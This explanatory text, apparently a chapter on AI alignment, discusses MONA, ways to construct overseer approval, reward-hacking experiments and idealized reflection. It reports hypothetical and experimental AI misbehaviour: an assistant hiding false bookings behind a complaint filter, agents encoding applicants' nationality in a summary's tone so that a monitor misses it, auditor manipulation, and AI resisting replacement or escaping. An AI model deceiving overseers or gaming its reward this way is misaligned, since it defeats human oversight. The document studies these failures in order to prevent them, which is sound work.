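A MONA agent gets its foresight from Hugh's ratings, so what it can learn depends on how he arrives at them. He might rely on his own judgement, ask better forecasters or wait to see what happens. The more his ratings depend on outcomes, the more reward the agent can usually earn in training, but some of that reward may come from hacks that Hugh doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, and the last turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

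### Six ways to rate a step

In the earlier example, Arthur sets up a filter that deletes complaints from restaurants, and a week later he books five tables under false names. Hugh could rate the filter in any of these ways:

1. Hugh forecasts how he would finish the task himself, and asks whether the filter would help him. He would book one table and keep the booking, so he has no use for a filter and gives it a low rating. This is one of the safest methods, but also the most restrictive, because Arthur gets no credit for starting a plan that Hugh couldn't finish.
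2. Hugh forecasts how useful the filter will be if Arthur carries on, without seeing what Arthur does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out, so Arthur can learn to do things that Hugh can't. The filter gets a high rating only if Hugh thinks he sees a good reason for it.
3. Hugh leaves the forecast to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. Arthur can then learn plans that the traders understand and Hugh doesn't. But a trader may realize that the filter will hide the false bookings, and bet that Hugh will be pleased in the end. Hugh sees only the high forecast, and approves.
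4. Hugh finishes the task himself, in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and bases his approval on the reward he gets. This avoids errors in forecasting. It also gives Arthur no reason to prepare a hack that Hugh would almost never complete. But if Hugh tends to book a spare table and forget to cancel it, the filter hides the complaint and earns his approval.
5. Arthur finishes the task in a simulator, and Hugh rates the filter by the result. Arthur can now get credit for plans that nobody foresaw, including the false bookings. The only protection comes from the simulator's flaws. If simulated restaurants never complain, for example, the filter is useless there and Arthur has no reason to set it up.
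6. Arthur finishes the task in the real world, and Hugh calculates his approval from the later rewards just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Arthur can learn everything that ordinary training could teach him, including every hack.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Better forecasts are not always safer, as the prediction market shows. A more skilled trader is more likely to notice that the filter will work, and has no reason to tell Hugh how. In the loan experiment, where an agent summarized applications and then decided on them, traders might notice that a summary hinted at the applicant's nationality. They would then predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent would earn it in an unintended way.

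Developers can also get approval from handwritten rules, a reward model or another AI system. They need the ratings only during training, so each one can take far longer than would be practical once the system is in use. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest using tournaments and whole research projects to produce them.

Arthur could also explain each action before Hugh rates it. This would help Hugh recognize good plans, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the explanations in a similar scheme to become more elaborate over time and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where the human auditors can't check the facts. He still considers this much less bad than an AI that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape.

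### Approval from a frozen model

Letting another model finish the task seems like a reasonable compromise. The agent being trained takes one step, a frozen copy that training never changes takes the rest, and the final reward becomes the approval for the first step. This requires no forecasting, and the agent can't benefit from coordinating with its future self. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment. The agent wrote each summary, a frozen model accepted or rejected the application, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision matched the recorded answer.

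The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The reward fell when the researchers again changed only the applicant's nationality. MONA had not produced this hack when the approval came from a language model that only read the summaries.

One-step training can lead to this. Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen model decides correctly 70% of the time when it reads neutral summaries. With the same rewards as before, neutral summaries earn an average of 0.4. If a warm tone for Welsh applicants and a doubtful one for English applicants raises the model's accuracy to 90%, slanted summaries earn an average of 0.8. The monitor finds nothing to penalize in either kind, so training favours the slanted ones.

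The frozen model didn't need to learn a code, because it already responded to tone as most readers would. Freezing the model prevents the two steps from learning to cooperate, but the agent can still learn how to influence the model. Approval now depends on the later loan decision, so the agent again has an incentive to control that decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

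The drawback of this advice is that seeing the consequences can help a rater recognize flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after a chatbot gives advice. A rater who sees a user follow bad advice and lose money is less likely to reward the chatbot for agreeing with the user. But the same simulation could also lead raters to reward the first half of a longer hack. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep consequences out of the ratings and reduce flattery in other ways, such as giving the rater more help.

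### An approval model learned from examples

In Camera Dropbox, the small grid world with the camera and the boxes, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval exactly, using a policy they had already trained to push in only one box. Developers who already had such a policy for a real task would have little reason to train another agent, so those without one would need to estimate the approval some other way.

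Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, made a small attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from recorded episodes. One estimates the probability of the intended behaviour after a given move, and the other the probability of the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 60% and 10% gets 0.5. In some versions he also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting them so that events given a probability of 60% happen about 60% of the time.

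The table compares Heath's best result with the original experiment. He did not repeat the long training runs and took the figures in the first two rows from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
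| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. It had about 1/650 as much training as the others, enough for roughly 30 episodes of the full 50 steps. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. An agent that can rarely get even one box into the hole will almost never manage to block the camera and push in both, whatever its approval rewards.

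The classifiers may also have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed approval from Camera Dropbox. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. A low rate of hacking may therefore just mean that the agent has learned very little.

Longer training should bring the agent closer to 99.9% if it needed more practice, but might not help if the classifiers were at fault. One test would be to train another agent for 1,536 steps with exact approval. If it also failed, the short training would be enough to explain the result. Heath acknowledges that longer training with learned approval could also bring the hacking back. He ran most settings only once, and 11.9% was the best result among several settings, so a repeat might well give a different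 figure.

The classifier that predicts hacks must also be trained on examples of hacks, but MONA is meant to protect developers who haven't noticed any. So even a fully trained agent with this approval would show only what MONA can do when someone already knows what the hack looks like.

### What approval can achieve in theory

MONA does not have to make an agent worse at its task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, it produces an optimal agent. Approval is ideal if it equals the total reward that the best possible player would be expected to earn from the next situation onwards. Writing V* for this total, training favours the action with the highest

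r(now) + V*(next situation).

Ordinary reinforcement learning defines an optimal action by the same formula, Bellman's condition. The agent therefore makes the best choice at every step, even though it is trained to maximize only the current step's approval, because that approval already includes all later rewards.

Hugh will rarely know V*. Another theorem covers the more realistic case where the approval comes from an expert who may be far from perfect. Let V(next situation) be the expert's expected total reward from that situation on. An agent trained on r(now) + V(next situation) then earns, on average, at least as much as the expert from every starting point.

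To see why, suppose the agent takes the first step and the expert does the rest. The agent chose the step with the highest expected total under this arrangement, and the expert's own step was one of the options, so the expected total can't be lower than if the expert had done everything. By the same argument, letting the agent take the second step too can't lower the expected total. Handing over the remaining steps one at a time leaves the agent doing the whole task, with an expected total at least as high as the expert's.

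The numbers in this example are illustrative, and all the rewards come after the first move.

| First move | Expert's reward afterwards | Best player's reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 5 | 6 |
| Better move | 6 | 7 |
| Strange move | 1 | 20 |

The expert plays the usual move and earns 5, as does an agent that imitates the expert perfectly. A MONA agent with the expert's approval compares 5 for the usual move, 6 for the better move and 1 for the strange move, and plays the better move. It earns at least 6, and perhaps 7 if it also improves on the expert's later moves. With ideal approval, it would compare 6, 7 and 20 for the same moves, and play the strange one.

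If Hugh accurately forecasts how well he would finish a task, Arthur should do at least as well as Hugh, and may do better. But the theorem assumes that Hugh knows exactly how well he would do from every situation Arthur might reach, including unfamiliar ones. If Hugh overestimates how well he would do after some move, Arthur may choose that move and do worse than Hugh would have.

The theorems also measure performance by the task's own reward, even if that reward is wrong. Camera Dropbox gives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole, so the highest-scoring policy blocks the camera. If the approval were ideal by that measure, MONA would teach the agent to block the camera too. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by taking the approval from a policy whose goal was to put only one box in the hole. Perfect foresight is safe only if it predicts the right reward, so a prediction market that accurately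 forecasts a flawed reward can cause the same problem.

Developers also can't safely remove the expert's limits by repeating the procedure. They could put the improved agent in the expert's place, use its prospects as the approval for a new agent, and so on. This is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, and in a small enough world it eventually finds the best possible play. In the example, it would find both the strange move and the blocked camera.

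### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how useful it would be. A MONA agent might try the move while exploring and win, but if the overseer rated the move poorly, training would make the agent less likely to play it again.

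This is the strange move in the table, whose value depends on later moves that the expert wouldn't find. Christiano's Arthur had the same limit in chess.

Go has exact rules for who has won, so nobody had to question whether AlphaGo's strange move had led to a real win. Most tasks have no such rules. If an agent earns a high reward with a strategy people can't understand, it may have discovered something they had missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer measures what they want. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't generally be relied on to notice the second case or to tell it apart from the first.

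Farquhar and colleagues propose a compromise for developers who want to recover some of the missing capability. Developers can train the agent on the rewards from its next few steps plus Hugh's approval of the position it reaches at the end of them. A longer window lets the agent discover more for itself. Rewards beyond the window don't count directly, but they can still influence what the agent learns to do in its later steps, which in turn affects the rewards inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably less dangerous than explicitly optimizing the later rewards, but they say its impact is hard to predict.

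### When good steps lead to the best result

The two theorems show that perfect approval is enough for the best result, but not how accurate the approval has to be. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give an exact condition. At each point in a task, one or more actions have the highest step rating, given everything that has happened so far. An agent that always follows these ratings is certain to get the best final result only if, at every point it might reach, all the top-rated actions are also among the best for the final result.

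The ratings don't have to be numerically correct. If Hugh rated every action twice as highly as it deserved, Arthur would still choose the same one. But errors matter if they rank a worse action above the best one, or if they tie a good action with a bad one for the highest rating, since Arthur may then choose either.

Scores for immediate progress often fail this condition. Suppose Arthur can make two phone calls to find out which of two restaurants has a free table. A regular customer's answer is right 60% of the time. An assistant manager will answer in code, and a waiter can explain the code. Either of these last two calls is useless alone, but together they give Arthur the correct answer. If Hugh rates each call by what Arthur learns from it, Arthur will call the customer first. He then has only one call left, so he ends up with a 60% chance of being right instead of certainty. Hugh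 can prevent this by giving the call to the assistant manager a high rating, as long as he knows that the waiter can explain the code.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect in a task where an agent pays for clues about a hidden answer and then guesses it. They trained small networks with different rewards and compared the results with two known strategies. One plans the whole sequence of clues and is the best possible strategy for the task. The other chooses each clue as if it were the last. Networks trained on the final result behaved most like the full planner, while those trained on immediate progress behaved most like the short-sighted strategy. They found the same difference when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on plain-English descriptions of the task.

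They then increased the discount factor γ in steps from 0 to 1, so that each action got more credit for later progress. The networks switched from mostly agreeing with the short-sighted strategy to mostly agreeing with the full planner when γ was between 0.5 and 0.7. The ratings satisfied the condition at every test point only once γ reached a value between 0.9 and 0.95.

Unlike the approval in MONA, the scores for immediate progress ignored an action's later consequences. The experiment therefore shows how much performance an agent loses when neither its training nor its ratings account for those consequences. Crediting actions for later rewards was also safe here because the final reward was correct. With a flawed reward, it could bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

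Wu and colleagues also describe a way to reward steps without changing which actions are best. Developers give each situation a number Φ, such as an estimate of how promising it is, and add

γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step. When the agent's training adds up the discounted rewards over a whole task, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so a bad estimate can't change the best plan. MONA can't rely on this, because it never adds up the steps. With only one step to consider, the agent moves to the situation with the highest combination of immediate reward and estimated promise, and an error in Φ can change its choice.

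By this condition, MONA gives up both Move 37 and the loan hack because, in each case, a sensible overseer would have rated another action above the one with the best measured result. Following the overseer would have lost AlphaGo a brilliant move, but in the loan task the agent lost only what it could have gained by using nationality.

### The cost of not learning from consequences

Byrnes thinks the cost could be far greater than a few missed moves. He examined a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who drew on Ought's essay and said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. In this version, the AI thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Auditors rate some proposals before anyone carries them out. Each rating changes only the thinking that produced that proposal, so training never rewards an action for its real-world results.

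Byrnes agrees that without a reward for real consequences, an AI can't gradually learn to seek money or influence by improper means. An AI trained in the ordinary way might gain a little of either, do better at its task as a result, and learn to do more of the same. But he estimates that for AI powerful enough to be dangerous, the loss of capability would be very large and might even be total, so that "this kind of AGI just plain can't do anything of significance". AGI here means AI with broad, humanlike abilities.

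One of his examples is an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in some self-driving cars. Suppose it proposes ten designs and engineers find that two work. The AI can read the test reports and use them in its next proposal. But if the auditors rated all ten designs equally before the tests, training won't strengthen the way of thinking that produced the two good ones. A human engineer would gradually develop an instinct for what works, while this AI would have to rely on its notes and on whatever instinct the auditors had.

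The auditors could learn from the tests and rate later proposals differently. This would recover some of the lost capability, but outcomes would also gradually start to influence their ratings again. If Hugh noticed that weeks with a complaint filter tended to go well, he might start to approve of filters without finding out about the false bookings.

Byrnes limits his objection to the kind of AI he expects, which would learn from experience through reinforcement learning, much as he thinks people do during their lives. He says it may not apply to large language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from human writing and so may have less to learn from the consequences of their own actions. But Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train these models with reinforcement learning over many steps. The more of a model's ability comes from that training, the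 more Byrnes's objection would apply.

The MONA paper gives several reasons to expect a smaller loss. People can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have thought of, and the theorem about experts shows that an agent can improve on whoever supplies its approval. MONA also lets an agent learn from immediate consequences, which Karnofsky's version does not. In the loan experiment, the MONA agent's reward for each decision came from the recorded answer. A frozen model making decisions from the same agent's summaries earned only about half as much reward, so the agent had learned much from the results of its decisions. The lidar engineers could do something similar if they had a quick and reliable test for each design, but they would still lose the lessons that take months to appear.

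Longer steps can also recover some of the lost performance. Karnofsky's version would let the AI think for five hours before proposing to send a single email. Byrnes points out that this would train it to plan ahead, invent strategies and predict how the auditors will react, since these skills can improve the proposal. The AI could become very capable without any reward for real-world consequences, but the same skills could help it carry out a harmful plan.

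Neither side has measured the loss in performance on a difficult real task. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinary one, which is encouraging, but the experiment was designed to make ordinary training go wrong. Testing Byrnes's claim would require a task with an accurate final reward, where success depended on lessons that no overseer could have supplied in advance.

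### When the loss may be worth accepting

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, partly because those systems could do only limited harm, so giving up useful strategies would have brought little benefit. They made an exception for safety requirements where developers can't accept even a few hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the training removes the failures the monitor can detect and leaves the ones it can't. In the loan experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced hidden signals in a 2024 model, so they advised developers who include a monitor's score in the reward not to optimize over the whole task unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

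The MONA paper predicts that the balance between safety and performance will change as AI systems become more capable. Developers can currently correct a reward hack by changing the reward and replacing the agent. This becomes harder if the agent does work that nobody can interrupt, has spread to too many computers, or resists being replaced. The paper says MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

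## Approval after hypothetical reflection

MONA needs ratings that someone or something actually produces. Arthur's original rule instead uses the rating Hugh would give an action if he considered it at length, which usually nobody gives. This longer reflection should let Hugh recognize a lie that would persuade him when he is busy. Whether this works depends on what the reflection consists of, whether Arthur can predict its conclusion, and what reason the real Hugh has to accept that conclusion.

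### From a few hours to a few centuries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a broader family of proposals "indirect normativity". EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designer describes a way to find out what is good rather than stating it directly.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to describe hypothetical reflection precisely. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, he starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment where it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's utility function U is whatever the modelled brain comes up with. The blog post compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), an exact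 definition even though nobody can compute the number. The AI would not have to run the whole process if it could reason about the likely result. Christiano did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

The reflection has to be extreme because U must rank whole futures. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes that judging futures well probably requires learning more than humanity yet knows, becoming a radically different and wiser person, and settling every open question about what kind of society we want. Rating one of Arthur's actions requires much less reflection, but both proposals have to specify the same four things.

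| | A few hours at a desk | The 2012 process |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Hugh | A mathematical model of one human brain |
| Conditions | An ordinary working day, with an understanding of the situation | An artificial environment built for reflection |
| Stopping point | A few hours | Centuries of experienced time |
| Question | How good is this action, from 0 to 1? | What should an AI maximize? |

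The name "Hugh" may be enough for a machine that understands language to identify the person. The 2012 proposal had to specify a brain mathematically, as the simplest model that fits a record of someone's inputs and outputs. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in such a model is also a decision about ethics. For example, its author is less charitable and less clear-headed when hungry, so a good model might leave hunger out. But people who have never been hungry may find it harder to sympathize with those who are. If a slightly wrong model mispredicted what the person does today, the error would be easy to catch, but nobody could check its predictions for the two-hundredth year of reflection.

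Choosing when to stop the reflection raises a similar difficulty. The blog post points out that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about how long to run a simulated philosopher. A few hours is also an arbitrary choice, but a much safer one, because Hugh's opinion after three hours is unlikely to differ much from his opinion after four, and he could check by trying both.

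The blog post also raises the concern that the brain might settle on a utility function slightly different from the right one, and that an AI maximizing it would then behave very differently from one with the right function. This is less of a danger for Arthur because he needs a new verdict for each action, so a mistake about one restaurant need not affect the next. But a flaw in how Hugh reflects could still affect all of Hugh's verdicts.

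### How reflection is supposed to remove approval-seeking

The argument has three premises:

1. After enough reflection, Hugh would see through flattery and error, and would give low ratings to actions that depend on them.
2. Arthur correctly predicts the ratings Hugh would give after this reflection.
3. Those ratings are the right standard for what Arthur does.

If the first two are true, flattering Hugh or hiding a failure gets a low predicted rating, so Arthur does something else. The third is necessary because Hugh's verdict can be uninfluenced by flattery and still be bad to act on, for instance if reflection has led him to an odd view of the world.

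### What thinking longer would reveal

Time to think helps people detect some kinds of flattery. A user who rereads a conversation may notice that the chatbot agreed with everything he said, including two things that contradict each other. But Hugh can't discover facts by reflection if he has no evidence for them. If all he has is Arthur's message that the table is booked, he would have to ring the restaurant to learn that the booking doesn't exist. Christiano's wording avoids this problem by supposing that Hugh "understood the current situation". For hidden failures, this assumption helps more than the extra time to think.

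In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a far more powerful kind of reflection. Hugh receives a question and has a few days to answer it. He may run experiments, write programs or consult a friend. He can also ask an oracle any other question, and it immediately gives his considered judgement, which is the answer he would have reached by the same process.

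To define this without going in circles, let J be any function that answers questions, and let R(J) be the answers Hugh gives after a few days with access to J. Then J is Hugh's considered judgement if

J = R(J),

so that further reflection leaves every answer unchanged.

Suppose Hugh is asked whether White can force a win from a chess position. He lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle, for each one, whether White wins from the resulting position. If any answer is yes, his answer is yes. The oracle's answers come from the same procedure one move later, and so on down to checkmate, which Hugh can recognize by himself. With some care over drawn games, Hugh could have perfect considered judgement about who wins even if he knew only the rules. He could also guard against manipulation by asking the oracle whether reading a given answer would lead him into a mistake.

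Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if answers may be random, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. Suppose Hugh decides whether an adviser is honest by asking the oracle that question and repeating its answer. Both "yes" and "no" then satisfy the equation. Christiano's more alarming example is a "virus", an answer that causes whoever reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. If every answer were the virus, reflection would leave them all unchanged. He considers anything so extreme unlikely, partly because Hugh can answer some questions without help. But he thinks that searching through every possible answer could turn up one that is very persuasive without being accurate. Reflection of this kind could therefore expose Hugh to manipulation even if Arthur never attempted it.

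Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where a step that corrects errors may itself introduce them. Suppose each round of checking corrects half of Hugh's wrong judgements but spoils 5% of his right ones. These numbers are illustrative. If 30% of his judgements start out wrong, one round reduces this to

0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.05 = 18.5%.

Further rounds of checking bring the share of errors down towards 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 9%. But if the share started at only 5%, checking would raise it towards the same 9%. Christiano's intuition is that a careful person can remove errors faster than new ones appear, since the oracle lets Hugh examine his own reasoning in almost unlimited detail.

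Reflection may also achieve nothing below some threshold of ability. Christiano writes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because a child doesn't know to ask how to approach such a question. He thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days to reflect is above this threshold. If there is no threshold, the child's failure suggests that adults will go wrong too, though he still expects their considered judgement to be much wiser than their current judgement.

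### When reflection changes what Hugh wants

The first premise also assumes that Hugh still cares about honesty after he has finished thinking. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano warns that Hugh's priorities might change if he thinks harder or finds himself in a thought experiment. Hugh might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. If he believed that the restaurant was simulated, he would have little reason to mind a lie told to its staff. The person modelled in the 2012 process would have good grounds for this belief.

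Christiano considers the problem particularly severe for the 2012 process and much less severe for approval-direction. He suggests asking what Hugh would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". This is close enough to real life that neither his values nor his beliefs should drift far. But such a short reflection also limits what Hugh can discover. A carefully disguised fraud might take weeks to uncover, and weeks in an artificial setting would give his priorities more time to change.

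Anyone who can already list ways a long reflection could go wrong has a reason not to treat its result as correct by definition. A defender can reply that the people inside the process would think of the same dangers, and could isolate one part of it while others inspected that part from outside. This helps if they notice the problem in time, but if the process has already changed what they want, they may see nothing to correct.

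Some changes of mind are improvements, and a process that prevented all of them would be useless. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) looks for a way to tell persuasion from something more like brainwashing. One test is whether the method would have worked whatever the message was. If a speaker could have convinced Hugh of anything, the fact that he convinced Hugh of a particular claim is little evidence for it. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also misses some cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him regards it as a trap, though he would regard it as a revelation if he read it. He has to decide whether his idealized reflection should include reading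 it.

### Predicting a verdict that nobody gives

Nobody observes the reflective verdict, so Arthur has to learn from a proxy, such as quick ratings. Suppose Hugh would rate a cheerful progress report 0.9 after a quick reading but 0.2 after a few hours of reflection. If Arthur is trained on quick ratings, he will predict 0.9, which matches his data exactly but is 0.7 higher than the reflective verdict. More quick ratings won't reduce this error, because they will also be 0.9.

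If the hypothetical reflection would take only a few hours, someone can occasionally carry it out. Developers could use random reviews, as in counterfactual oversight, to measure how far Hugh's quick ratings were from his considered ones and train Arthur on the difference. They can't do anything comparable for centuries of reflection. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers being able to make this check an important advantage of rating actions instead of whole futures.

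His scheme for considered judgement shows how much can go wrong even with an excellent predictor. The predictor keeps a log of past questions and Hugh's answers, and J(Q) is its prediction of what would follow question Q in the log. For 99% of questions, the system simply uses the prediction. The rest of the time, it also does the following:

1. It generates a random question.
2. Hugh spends a few days answering it, and can consult the predictor as his oracle.
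3. The system adds the question and his answer to the log.

If the predictions are perfect, J must equal R(J), because Hugh's answer always follows the question in the log. But almost all random strings of text are meaningless. As the Arbital essay points out, a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that anyone wants answered. Hugh might also behave strangely if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method. To fix this, Christiano proposes having the predictor learn what kinds of questions people really ask, and drawing the training questions from its predictions instead of uniformly at random.

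Even then, the log contains what Hugh said with the help of the current predictions, which isn't his considered judgement until the predictor is perfect. Poor predictions may mislead him, and the predictor then learns from the resulting answer. Christiano deliberately began with a very powerful predictor, and said that scaling the approach down to realistic ones would need many new ideas.

Outsiders may also have a reason to influence Arthur's predictions. Suppose someone runs a million simulated copies of Arthur and arranges for the simulated Hugh to approve of sending that person money. If the real Arthur can't tell whether he is one of the copies, he may predict that his own Hugh will approve too. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano lists this as a concern about training on observed judgements and says it is hard to know how serious it will be.

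The second premise is therefore much more plausible when developers can sample the reflection than when they can only describe it. Sampling doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection about the ten barrels, though, in which nine answers of "red" gave the machine no information about the white balls in the tenth. Hugh's considered view of restaurant bookings may likewise be a poor guide to his considered view of a subject nobody has asked him about yet.

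### Why the ideal Hugh should have authority

Even if Arthur could perfectly predict what Hugh would approve of after reflection, the real Hugh might still ask why a hypothetical version of himself should govern him.

Ideal observer theories in ethics hold that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, and that this approval makes it right. Carlsmith examines a more personal version, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for Hugh if, and because, he would value it after some procedure had idealized him, for instance by giving him all the relevant information. The ideal Hugh serves as a kind of adviser to the real one.

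This view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without supposing that values exist independently of anyone. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. In another example, a woman feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she realized it came from wanting to impress a friend.

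It is hard to say which procedure is ideal. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Enoch, in which the ideal judge of the time is the person whose judgement matches the actual time. An accurate watch makes someone a better judge because it helps them get the time right. Similarly, if there is a fact about how Arthur ought to act, independent of what anyone thinks, Hugh's reflection deserves trust to the extent that it tends to find that fact. If there is no such fact, Hugh can't choose a procedure for its accuracy, and Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose one.

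One option is to give Hugh full information and accept whatever he then values. This prevents mistakes like the one about the puppy. But no human brain could hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, explains that the world isn't conscious, and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became that being, but he can't tell from this whether the being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information may also fail to settle conflicts between a person's values, and the values he ends up with could depend on the order in which he learns the facts.

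Another way is to use the procedure that Hugh favours now. But he may be undecided or favour a bad one. Some people would happily choose a process that locked in their beliefs early and kept them from ever discovering that they were deceived.

The remaining way to choose a procedure is to use the one an idealized Hugh would favour, but this is circular unless someone has already specified how to idealize him. A weaker test is whether the person a procedure produces would endorse it, but this is far too easy to pass. Someone could brainwash Hugh into wanting only paperclips and also make him grateful for the brainwashing.

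### The piano and the charity

Two ordinary reflection procedures can give different results. Carlsmith describes a man who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that donating the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, or saw the effects of his gift, he would want to donate instead.

Suppose Hugh has $10,000 and has told Arthur to do whatever Hugh would think best with it. In one procedure for reflection, Hugh spends a few hours at his desk with the figures, and in the other he spends the same amount of time at a clinic, talking to parents of children with malaria. The ratings are illustrative.

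| | Buying the piano | Giving to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| After hours at the desk | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| After hours at the clinic | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Arthur buys the piano if "upon reflection" means reflection at the desk, and gives the money away if it means reflection at the clinic. He correctly predicts what Hugh would approve of in both cases. Hugh knows the same figures in each case, and nobody flatters him or tells him anything false. The first two premises are therefore true, but they don't determine what Arthur should do.

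Arthur could average the two verdicts. If the clinic verdict has weight w, the piano gets 0.8 − 0.5w and the charity gets 0.7 + 0.2w, so the charity wins when w is above one seventh. But somebody has to choose w, and consulting the reflective Hugh doesn't help, because his answer could depend on where he reflects. At his desk, he might say that nobody makes sound decisions about money in a room full of sick children, while at the clinic he might say that the desk had kept him from understanding what the figures meant.

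### What defenders can say

One reply is that the disagreement may be temporary. With more time and experience, both Hughs might reach the same view, and perhaps most sensible procedures lead to it. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but it is an unconfirmed hope about human psychology. If Hugh has little idea what he values, he can reasonably defer anyway, since he gains if the procedures converge and loses nothing if they don't. But if he has settled convictions, he could lose a great deal by giving them up for the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure.

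Carlsmith finds more comfort in tolerating some vagueness. His possible ideal selves may disagree about many things, but hardly any would want him to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, he has good reason to avoid it, even though no single one is the true standard.

This reply suits approval-direction well, because a designer can rule out the worst kinds of approval-seeking without knowing what Hugh would ultimately value. Hugh at the desk and Hugh at the clinic would both reject a forged bank statement, a threat or a rewritten ratings file, and probably the lie about the restaurant critic too. Flattery is harder, because people disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins. If Hugh buys the piano and plays it badly, he might want frank criticism from Arthur after one afternoon of reflection and some kindness after another.

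Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject such a self and the procedure that produced it, because what the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

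Hugh has this freedom when he makes his own decisions. He may lose it when Arthur acts for him, because Arthur follows the reflective Hugh's judgment, and the real Hugh learns of that judgment only from what Arthur does. A designer could restore some of this freedom by having Arthur ask how good it would be to give the money away without checking with Hugh first, rather than just how good it would be to give it away. Hugh at his desk would probably give acting without checking a low rating, but Hugh at the clinic might not, since he knows that the Hugh Arthur would check with hasn't been to the clinic and will probably choose the piano.

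If both do prefer that Arthur ask, the real Hugh has to decide in the few minutes he can spare, with whatever Arthur chooses to tell him about pianos and malaria.

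## Overseers strengthened by AI assistance

The real Hugh has only a few minutes for each decision, but he can have help. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggested that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, advise him while he rates, or oversee Arthur's own more powerful successor. Someone who judges with this kind of help is an amplified overseer. Unlike hypothetical reflection, amplification produces actual ratings that developers can train on. In *Abstract approval-direction*, however, Christiano considered it a big open question whether the help would leave people well enough informed to judge an AI system's decisions.

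### The loop

Suppose the current Arthur is about as capable as a junior assistant, and developers want a better one.

1. They give Hugh several copies of the current Arthur.
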